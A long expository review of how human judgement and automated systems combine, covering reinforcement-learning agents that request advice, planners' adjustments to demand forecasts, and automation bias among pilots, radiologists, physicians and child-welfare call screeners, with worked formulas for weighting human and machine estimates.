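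The loop shows clearly how a plausible rule can go wrong, but the measured damage was smaller than this description implies. Golivand and colleagues checked each learned policy against three rules that the language model GPT-5 had written for playing the game well. The agent satisfied all three without advice, and also with the ladder rule alone. It dropped to two only when the researchers combined the ladder rule with extra rewards.

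Golivand and colleagues also let the agent request advice. After each round of training, the agent looked for the situation in which it was least sure what to do. It measured this by entropy,

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a and the sum covers all the actions. With four equally likely actions and natural logarithms, H is 1.39, the maximum. If one action has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H is about 0.17. The agent asked an expert about the situation with the highest H. It then followed the advice only some of the time, which left it room to find something better.

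In Blocks World, where the task is to stack scattered blocks into a single tower, an agent that could ask five questions earned more reward throughout training than one that couldn't ask any. Golivand and colleagues present this result only as a graph. In Kangaroo with a monkey added as a threat, the agent satisfied one of four GPT-5 rules both without advice and with the ladder rule. When it could request advice up to three times, it satisfied three rules, and when the expert also said which features of the situation justified the advice, it satisfied all four. In the submarine game Seaquest, a reason such as "oxygen is low" lets the agent reuse one answer whenever oxygen is low.

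These results don't establish that agents should ask for advice when they are uncertain instead of receiving rules in advance, because the requested advice differed from the ladder rule in content as well as timing. No agent asked the same number of questions about randomly chosen situations, so some of the benefit may have come from having more advice. An agent that uses entropy to decide when to ask also won't ask when it is confidently wrong, because its entropy is low. The paper describes the advisor as a human expert but reports no participants, so its results are little evidence of how ordinary people would answer.

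### When a poor advisor still helps

All these methods use a teacher to speed up learning, and in principle the teacher could leave once the agent had learned the task. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) argue that some agents need a person permanently, even if that person makes worse decisions than the agent does.

In one simulation, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician observes the patient's hormone level, mood and financial circumstances, but the agent observes only the hormone level because the other two are private. The agent has an exact model of how the drug works in every kind of patient, yet it does no better than random choice because it can't tell which kind of patient it has. The physician does worse than random. An agent that observes both the hormone level and the physician's intended decision outperforms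 the physician and the first agent.

A person who makes worse decisions than an agent can still help it by seeing something the agent can't. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be up or down, and the right action depends on its position. An agent that can't see the switch is right 50% of the time. A person can see it but misunderstands what it means, and chooses the right action only 30% of the time. If the agent learns that the person is usually wrong, it can do the opposite of what the person intends and be right 70% of the time.

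The person's errors are useful because they depend on the switch. If someone ignored the switch, they would be right half the time, and reversing their choices would gain nothing. The policy-shaping formula gives the same result. With C = 0.3, a single positive judgement means the action has a 30% chance of being right, so the agent should avoid it. In this example, a teacher who is right 30% of the time is more useful than one who is right 55% of the time, as long as the agent knows which teacher it has.

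To benefit from an advisor who is usually wrong, the agent must observe the person's intended action before each of its own choices. Records of past decisions aren't enough, because they don't show what the person intends now. The agent must also observe enough outcomes to learn how the person's intentions relate to the right action, which can take a while. An advisor who is right 30% of the time will be right about six times in 20 decisions, but someone guessing at random between two actions would do that badly or worse about 6% of the time. Finally, the relationship must stay the same. If the person notices that the agent always does the opposite and starts to name the action they don't want, the agent will carry out the person's real intention and be right only 30% of the time until it relearns the pattern.

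Zhang and Bareinboim prove that an agent that makes the best use of the person's intentions never does worse than one that ignores them. They also prove that the intentions add nothing if they depend only on what the agent can already see. They call advice indispensable whenever it contains some information about the hidden state, but this is too strong, because information helps only if it is strong enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose the switch is up 80% of the time and the person is still right 30% of the time in either position. When the person's intention points to "up", the switch is up in 63% of cases. When it points to "down", the switch is up in 90%. The agent should act as if the switch were up in both cases, so it is right 80% of the time with or without the person.

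Krening and Feigh report that teachers get frustrated with agents that follow advice only some of the time, because the agents seem to disregard it. An agent that did the opposite of what its teacher intended would probably frustrate people more, and if they stopped answering, it would lose its source of information.

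## Planners adjusting automated demand forecasts

A reinforcement learner can learn from its rewards that its teacher was wrong. The forecasting programs that companies use to plan production and stock usually can't correct a planner's mistake this way, because the planner's figure replaces the program's. But these overrides are unusually easy to evaluate. The program forecasts next month's sales of a product, a planner raises or lowers the figure, and actual sales later show which was closer. Researchers therefore have a machine-alone baseline for every decision and don't need a stand-in like the obedient drone operator.

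The baseline has a weakness because a company can't sell more than it has in stock, and it orders stock based on the planner's figure. If a planner lowers a forecast too far and stock runs out, recorded sales may end up close to the lowered forecast and make it look accurate.

### Forecasts from four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers of drugs, food and household cleaning products. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

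*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, describes the routine in detail. The program extrapolated from past sales, mostly with forms of exponential smoothing, which gives recent sales the most weight. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to discuss its figures, along with promotions, weather, stock levels and news about customers. They changed 61% to 92% of the forecasts, depending on the manufacturer. The retailer's planners changed 8% in one product group and 14% in another. At the manufacturers, the median increase was 20% and the median cut was 14%, but a few very large increases raised the mean increase to 57%.

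The table shows the error as a percentage of actual sales, before and after the planners' changes. The means leave out the most extreme errors.

| Adjustments | Number | Mean error, program | Mean error, planner | Median error, program | Median error, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
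| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell, but the mean error rose by more than ten points because a minority of very bad increases outweighed many modest improvements.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the manufacturers gained an average of 3.6 percentage points from all adjustments. They say the gain would have exceeded 20 points if the companies had allowed only downward adjustments. The larger figure seems to be the average gain on the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, including those that planners would no longer have raised, the gain would be about 9.3 points, still more than twice what the planners achieved.

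Percentage errors also exaggerate the contrast between upward and downward changes. A forecast of 300 when sales are 100 has an error of 200%, but a forecast of 100 when sales are 300 has an error of 67%. Forecasting too high can therefore produce huge percentage errors, which makes bad increases look worse and cuts to forecasts that were far too high look better.

The retailer's program was a poor benchmark. Assuming that next week's sales would equal the latest figure gave a lower mean error than either the program or the planners, whether the planners had raised the program's forecast, lowered it or left it alone. Better software could have improved on this program, as it could have on the drone planner with its short search paths.

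### When an adjustment reduces the error

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, measure an adjustment by comparing it with the change that would have made the forecast perfect:

β = (planner's forecast − program's forecast) / (actual sales − program's forecast)

The planner's error equals the program's error multiplied by |1 − β|, so a perfect adjustment has β = 1. If β is between 0 and 1, the planner moved in the right direction but not far enough, and if it is above 1, the planner overshot. Either way, the adjustment reduces the error as long as β is below 2. A negative β means the planner moved the wrong way, which always increases the error.

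In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the program forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580. The ideal change is −20 and the planner's is +50, so β is −2.5 and the error grows from 20 units to 70, 3.5 times its original size.

At the manufacturers, 34% of upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of downward ones. The size of an adjustment mattered more than whether it was upward or downward. Among upward adjustments, 55% of those smaller than the median were in the right direction, little better than chance, compared with 74% of the larger ones. For downward adjustments, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that making a large change takes some courage, so planners tend to do it only when they have good information.

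Petropoulos and colleagues applied their measure to 18,192 monthly adjustments across 774 sales series at a multinational drug company. Only 49% of the adjustments improved accuracy, which is not in itself a sign of skill, because tiny changes in random directions would also help about half the time. Another 25.4% made the program's error more than twice as large. Overall, the planners' forecasts were 2.1% less accurate than the program's.

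### Six studies together

To see whether such results were typical, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies with a common method. Adjustments typically reduced bias and improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones, particularly large ones, typically improved them.

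Results varied widely across the datasets. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite an earlier version of the analysis for a range of 16.5% to 84.4% in what they call improvements in forecast value added, apparently the share of products for which adjustment improved accuracy. Adjusting the program's forecasts would hurt a company at the bottom of that range but help one at the top a lot. The share also doesn't measure the size of the gains, since a product whose error falls by one unit counts as much as one whose error falls by a thousand.

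Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners effectively used relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. This weakens the usual case for adjusting forecasts, which is that planners can account for things missing from the program's data, such as next month's promotion. Like the physician's observation of a patient's mood, a planner's private information helps only if it reaches the final decision in a usable form.

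### Optimism and stock targets

Optimism is the most obvious explanation for the bad increases. Sales and marketing staff want their promotions to work, and Fildes and Goodwin suspect that planners pick up their enthusiasm. The manufacturers' planners adjusted in the wrong direction more often when they raised forecasts than when they lowered them, and they were also more likely to overshoot. Mistimed promotions don't seem to explain the wrong-way adjustments. If the expected sales had arrived a month late, the next month's adjustment should usually have been right, but 43% of the upward adjustments that followed a wrong-way one were also in the wrong direction.

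The retailer's results are much weaker evidence of optimism, because its planners' "forecasts" were often estimates of the stock needed to cover all but the most extreme demand. If the program forecast sales of 500, they might enter 550 to avoid running out. Comparing the 550 with actual sales makes a sensible safety margin look like an error. The habit still caused problems, because colleagues could mistake the figure for expected sales, and nobody had worked out how large the margin should be.

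Planners may confuse forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock, even when they have clear instructions. In earlier laboratory experiments described by Fahimnia and colleagues, forecasters raised their estimates when given targets for keeping products in stock, although they had been told to estimate the most likely demand and were paid for accuracy. Fahimnia and colleagues' 2024 experiment compared in-stock targets of 85% and 98.5% among 313 participants, over 85% of them experienced forecasters. Participants were more prone to forecast too high during promotions when the target was 98.5%. Whether a product was perishable made no clear difference, even though unsold perishable goods go to waste.

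Fahimnia and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by De Baets and Harvey in which participants forecast too low during promotions and too high in normal periods. That result is hard to reconcile with a general optimism about sales. The planners at the manufacturers may have forecast too high because of pressure from colleagues or fear of empty shelves, which a laboratory task may not reproduce.

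### Recent errors

*Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) lists a large error in the previous forecast among the things that prompt an adjustment. Petropoulos and colleagues found that after an adjustment had more than doubled the program's error, planners at the drug company tended to make another large change in the same direction rather than over-correct. The next adjustment also more than doubled the error about 33% of the time, compared with 23% after less damaging adjustments.

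Petropoulos and colleagues considered whether planners persisted because they were guarding against shortages, waiting for chance to even things out, or expecting a delayed event, but none of these explanations fitted the data well. The researchers concluded that planners probably relied on unreliable information, or misread what they had, and kept to their view after it proved wrong. Differences between products could account for part of the pattern, because a product that is hard to forecast will have more bad adjustments in every month, and therefore more in consecutive months.

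Planners at the four companies studied the latest movements in sales closely and often ignored older data. This sometimes helped. Adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement reduced the median error by 6.1 points after a rise in sales and 12.1 points after a fall, while adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. But Fildes and colleagues (2006) also tested statistically how planners used what they knew, and found that planners typically gave too little weight to the error in their latest forecast.

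The companies' software made such learning difficult. It didn't show past errors clearly. Three of the four systems let planners record why they had changed a forecast, but planners used this feature so haphazardly that they couldn't later explain their changes from the notes.

### Wanting to contribute

Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners may make some small adjustments only to show that they have done their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then approve later ones with little scrutiny once they feel they have justified the meeting. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that managers may also interfere to gain a sense of ownership over figures from a program they don't trust.

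This evidence is thin. The meeting story is an anecdote, and a planner who learned something relevant but uncertain would also make a small change. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to find out what planners knew when they made each change, or vary whether colleagues could see who made it.

Adjusting forecasts can take considerable effort. The drug manufacturer held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours. Fildes and Goodwin (2021) followed forecasting at a pharmaceutical company over 15 years in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*. *Stability and Innovation in the Use of Forecasting Systems*, a working-paper version, reports that managers put considerable effort into overrides that often only reduced accuracy.

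Banning small adjustments would save some of this time, but it might not improve the forecasts. Fildes and colleagues (2006) simulated removing the smallest half of adjustments from later data. The mean error rose for the manufacturers' adjustments in both directions and for the retailer's downward adjustments, and fell only slightly for the retailer's upward ones. Many of the small downward adjustments had been in the right direction, and the ban left the large, damaging increases in place.

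### How much weight a planner's estimate deserves

A company doesn't have to choose between the planner's figure and the program's. It can combine them, and a short calculation gives the best weight for each. Suppose that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. Let m be the spread (standard deviation) of the machine's errors, h the spread of the human's, and r the correlation between them. If the company gives the human estimate a weight of w and the machine's a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

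V = (1 − w)²·m² + w²·h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·m·h

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w·(m² + h² − 2r·m·h) = m² − r·m·h

so the best weight on the human estimate is

w = (m² − r·m·h) / (m² + h² − 2r·m·h)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, which is positive whenever they differ, so the weight is positive only if r is below m/h. A person who is more accurate than the machine always gets positive weight, because m/h is then above 1. A less accurate person gets positive weight only if their errors are different enough from the machine's.

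Suppose the machine's errors have a spread of m = 10, the person's have a spread of h = 15, and the correlation between them is r = 0.3. The numerator is then 100 − 45 = 55 and the denominator is 325 − 90 = 235, so the best weight on the person is about 0.23. The combined estimate has a spread of about 9.3, slightly better than the machine's 10, even though the person is much less accurate. But a simple average of the two has a spread of about 10.2, so giving the person too much weight can be worse than ignoring them.

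If r = 0.8, which is above m/h (0.67), the best weight becomes −0.24, and the company should move its forecast slightly away from the person's estimate. In practice few companies would know r well enough to try this, so the sensible weight is zero.

Planners' errors can easily have a high correlation, r, with the program's, because planners usually start from its figure and look at the same sales history, and so inherit many of its errors. They can lower r by making good use of information the program lacks. Better software also raises the standard they have to meet. If the program's error, m, falls from 10 to 5 while the planner's, h, stays at 15 and r at 0.3, the best weight on the planner's forecast drops from 0.23 to about 0.01.

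The same formula gives the best weight, w, for an adjustment (the planner's figure minus the program's). With w = 0.45, a company would apply 45% of each change the planner proposed. The combined variance rises equally on either side of the best weight, so accepting an adjustment in full (w = 1) beats ignoring it (w = 0) only if the best weight is above one half.

### Correcting the planners' bias

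The formula assumes unbiased estimates, but the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts too much. Fildes and colleagues (2006) therefore estimated separate weights for upward and downward adjustments. They fitted the weights on roughly the first 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows the weights for each group of companies and the mean errors on the later forecasts, with median errors in brackets.

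| Adjustments | Best weight | Program alone | Planner | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 0.45 | 32.3% (21.0%) | 42.5% (21.7%) | 32.9% (18.9%) |
| Manufacturers, downward | 0.99 | 52.6% (19.2%) | 29.8% (18.3%) | 28.6% (18.4%) |
| Retailer, upward | 0.27 | 30.3% (26.1%) | 47.7% (41.8%) | 27.4% (21.1%) |
| Retailer, downward | 0.62 | 35.2% (28.0%) | 23.6% (19.4%) | 18.9% (11.8%) |

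Both weights are below one half for upward adjustments, where accepting the planners' changes in full raised the mean error, and above one half for downward adjustments, where full acceptance lowered it. This fits the rule about one half, but only approximately, because the correction also scaled the program's own forecast slightly. The researchers fitted the weights to sales rather than to percentage errors, so the lopsidedness of percentage errors can't explain why upward changes got lower weights. Random error in the planners' judgement would also reduce the weights, but not obviously more for increases than for cuts.

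The manufacturers' planners needed almost no correction when they lowered forecasts. When they raised forecasts, the correction removed most of the damage, but the corrected forecasts' mean error was no better than the program's. Their median error was about two points lower, so the upward changes contained some useful information. The correction helped the retailer more, though part of that gain came from turning stock levels back into sales forecasts.

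The manufacturers' mean errors should be compared with some caution. Fildes and colleagues also tested halving every adjustment, and reported a mean error of 49.3% for the manufacturers' downward changes. If the averages for all the methods covered the same forecasts, that figure could be no higher than 41.2%, the midpoint between the program's mean error and the planners'. The averages must therefore cover somewhat different forecasts, perhaps because the researchers removed different extreme errors for each method.

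Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets also found that a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts in their larger dataset. But such a correction may stop working over time, because planners who know the company will halve their increases can double them, and those who feel ignored may put less effort into their estimates.

*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) instead examines a method that requires less of planners. Its two case studies, covering more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions, found that planners were good at choosing whether to raise or lower a forecast and how much to cut it, but poor at choosing how much to raise it. A method built on these strengths performed about as well as more traditional ones and, in an online experiment, reduced planning time by 38%. In the four-company study, however, a third of the manufacturers' increases went the wrong way, so a company would need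 to check its own planners' record before relying on them to choose the direction.

### From accuracy to profit

A more accurate forecast helps a company little unless it improves stock decisions. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment that measured how overrides affected profit at a chain of spare-parts shops. An algorithm set stock levels on its own for some products, while for others merchants could override the forecasts it used. Allowing overrides raised profit by an average of 4.92%.

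The merchants also improved the forecasts. Their adjustments had a variance of 2,361, which on its own would have made the forecasts less accurate. But the adjustments tended to offset the algorithm's errors, with a covariance of −2,065. The variance of the forecast error changes by the variance of the adjustments plus twice this covariance, so it fell by about 1,768. These figures imply a best weight of about 0.87 on the merchants' adjustments, well above one half.

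In the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, the mean squared error for the 521 products still in their growth phase was 5.98 with automation alone and 2.35 with merchants involved. For the nearly 17,000 established products, it was about 2.25 either way. This is consistent with merchants helping most when the algorithm has little sales history.

But merchants still raised profit on established products with high margins. The top fifth of products by the previous year's gross margin accounted for about 97% of the total benefit from overrides. In three of the lower-margin deciles, profits were higher without overrides, though the evidence for one of these was weak. The chain could therefore have kept nearly all of the benefit by having merchants review only the top fifth.

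## Pilots, doctors and call screeners checking a machine's output

Planners who adjust sales forecasts often change figures they should have left alone. People who check a machine's warnings, diagnoses or risk scores can make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, and let through errors they could have corrected. Researchers usually study this by planting errors in a machine's output and counting how many of the errors people catch. They leave out an alert to test for errors of omission and give a wrong instruction to test for errors of commission.

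### Flying with an unreliable monitor

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated monitor with people who had none. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a monitor that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned this group that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said that the gauges and map were always accurate.

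Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the monitor missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without one missed only 3% of them. Those with the monitor also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though their instruments showed the right answer. Skitka's more detailed report to NASA, *Automation*, adds that 23% of the students with the monitor followed all six wrong instructions and only one student followed none.

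The comparison group's results show that the unannounced events were easy enough to see. The errors of commission have no such comparison, because that group received no instructions to follow.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alert system gave a false engine-fire warning. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so a pilot's report of having checked is weak evidence that the pilot did.

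### What the students added to the monitor

The monitor hurt students' performance on the 12 events it got wrong but improved it on the other 88. Students with the monitor responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, unaided participants outperformed the others, but this is true only of the events where the monitor failed.

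So the monitor clearly helped the students, but there is no clear evidence that the students helped the monitor. Their score of 88.7 was only 0.7 above the 88 events on which the monitor was right, a difference well within the range that chance could produce. They corrected about 5.6 of its 12 errors but responded wrongly to about 5.0 of the 88 events it got right. The scoring also slightly inflated the students' result, because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even if they pressed the wrong button.

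A student who followed the monitor every time would have scored 88 without looking at the gauges. A supervisor who copies the machine therefore adds nothing as an advisor. This can be dangerous if other people rely on the check. Suppose a machine errs 5% of the time and an independent checker catches four out of five errors, which leaves an error rate of 1%. If the checker approves everything, the rate stays at 5%, but managers may believe it is 1% because every decision has a second approval.

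### Radiologists and wrong ratings

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a similar test that Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but presented as a new AI product's. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

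Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

The table applies the earlier formula to both experiments, where b is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that people corrected, and s is the share of its right choices that people changed to wrong ones. The calculation for the radiologists assumes that the reported rates apply to the last 40 mammograms, on which the simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

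| People checking | b | c | s | c/s | c/s needed to break even | Change from machine alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the flight monitor | 12% | 47.0% | 5.6% | 8.3 | 7.3 | +0.7 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 1.0 | 2.3 | −8.3 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 30% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 1.3 | 2.3 | −5.7 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 30% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 | 2.3 | +1.3 |

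The two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every AI suggestion. They accepted most of the AI's errors and rejected about a fifth of its correct ratings.

The mammogram experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect the loss of useful help. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the markings and 23% with them. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the results do show that false AI findings changed judgements readers would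 otherwise have got right.

### Physicians and flawed language-model advice

A language model gives a doctor a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

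Physicians given sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

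Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, so the loss presumably fell on the other three, where it would average about 28 points. This trial, like the mammogram experiment, had no group that worked without AI advice, so it can't show how much of the 28 points came from participants being misled and how much from their missing out on correct advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) helps separate errors caused by the AI's advice from errors physicians would have made anyway. Physicians saw the AI's suggestions in some simulated consultations, while in others the AI ran in the background and its suggestions were hidden. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if it was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. Some cases evidently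 mislead both physicians and AI, so automation bias doesn't explain all 29 matching errors. The difference between these rates is a better estimate of the AI's influence, but it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Planted errors may also be harder or easier to catch than the ones a model makes on its own. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of the fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. They often described the fabrications as mild, such as an assumption about a patient's sex. Because the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' own reports, it leaves out any fabrications they failed to recognise.

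Advice that is sometimes wrong can still improve physicians' accuracy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time, but they also gave up their own right answer 35.4% of the time when the model was wrong. Overall, they corrected many more answers than they spoiled.

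### A fault in a child-welfare score

In these experiments, people often accepted errors that researchers had planted. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a real system that went wrong by accident and found that people checked it much better. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be taken into care or that someone would report the family again. If the predicted risk of the child being taken into care was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

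Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from false information. Most of the scores it displayed were still correct or nearly correct. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made.

The workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabelled that way. The difference was larger when the tool had understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They investigated about the same share of the cases that should have been mandatory whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of care was more than 12 points too low. They did less well with overstated scores. They were not clearly less likely to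 investigate a case whose score was too high, except at the top of the scale.

Besides the score, the workers had the content of the call, and they could look up the family's records in the county's data system, which still showed the correct history when the tool had read it as zero. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool displayed only a score, with no explanation or list of inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

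The workers may not have recognised that the scores were wrong. Someone who relied mainly on the call and the records, and gave the score little weight, would produce much the same pattern, because good information about a family tends to agree with the correct score. But the workers did not ignore the tool altogether, since they investigated 71% of would-be mandatory cases after its introduction, up from 58% before. They may have used the score mostly when the call left them unsure.

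The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so call workers could agree with it and still be wrong. The results of investigations are better evidence. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated, but for only 15% of the others. The call workers had apparently found families who needed help, despite the low scores.

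The students in the flight simulator also had correct information, so access to it can't fully explain the difference. But they had ten seconds to check a gauge before it returned to normal, and they had to keep steering while they did. The call workers had time to look things up and long practice at deciding without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether workers who joined after the tool arrived would do as well.

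### Why people follow a wrong machine

Most explanations start with people checking less. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. Her team also suggested that people put in less effort and feel less responsible when they share a task with a computer, and that they treat the computer as an authority. In the flight experiment, a student who verified every instruction would have found a wrong one only about once in 16 checks. Students who believed that the monitor had taken over responsibility for an event made more errors of both kinds.

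Someone can also see the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls this strong automation bias, and uses "weak automation bias" for cases where the person never consults the evidence. The distinction matters for prevention because making a gauge easier to read will help someone who hasn't looked at it, but not someone who looked and still believed the computer. Error counts like those from the flight experiment don't show which kind of bias occurred.

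Trust built on past reliability is another plausible cause, and Dratsch and colleagues tried to create it by starting with ten correct suggestions. But every participant saw these, so their effect is unknown. People's stated trust in a machine also seems to be a poor predictor of how much they will rely on it. The students in the flight simulator thought their monitor gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more of the drug, regardless of the physicians' attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was.

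Students who thought the monitor gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors. But they answered the question after the flights, so they may have remembered more of its mistakes because they had caught them.

The evidence on workload is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. But in the flight experiment, students who followed more of the wrong instructions tended to find the task easier. The monitor didn't improve their steering or make the work feel easier, so there is no sign that it freed attention for checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify.

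### Training and accountability

In a second flight experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Students flew alone or in pairs, and some saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Some learned that they could check the monitor's instructions, some learned that they had to, and some learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Only this last training made a significant difference. It cut the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't reduce errors of omission, where a missing alert gives even a trained person no cue to check.

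Adding a second person had no significant effect on either kind of error, although the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which may have distracted them. The 2025 trial in Pakistan is further evidence that training isn't a complete remedy. But all the physicians in that trial were trained, so it doesn't show whether they would have done worse without training.

Findings on accountability conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias. When Mosier and colleagues made professional pilots accountable for their performance, they found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. It probably also matters which decisions people have to justify. The call workers in Allegheny County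 needed approval to reject a mandatory label but not to accept one, which gave them a reason to accept it.

### Explanations

An explanation should in theory let people see where the machine went wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without a language model, and others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone.

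Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors, but their data only partly support this. Radiologists shown the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, while those shown a bare diagnosis followed one 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Those shown a ranked list did so much more often, 63% to 80% of the time. The model, GPT-4, was also right more often when it produced step-by-step reasoning (80% of cases compared with 75%). When the researchers included only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this also removed cases in which the model's help made more of a difference. The model alone did better than every group of radiologists in all their main comparisons.

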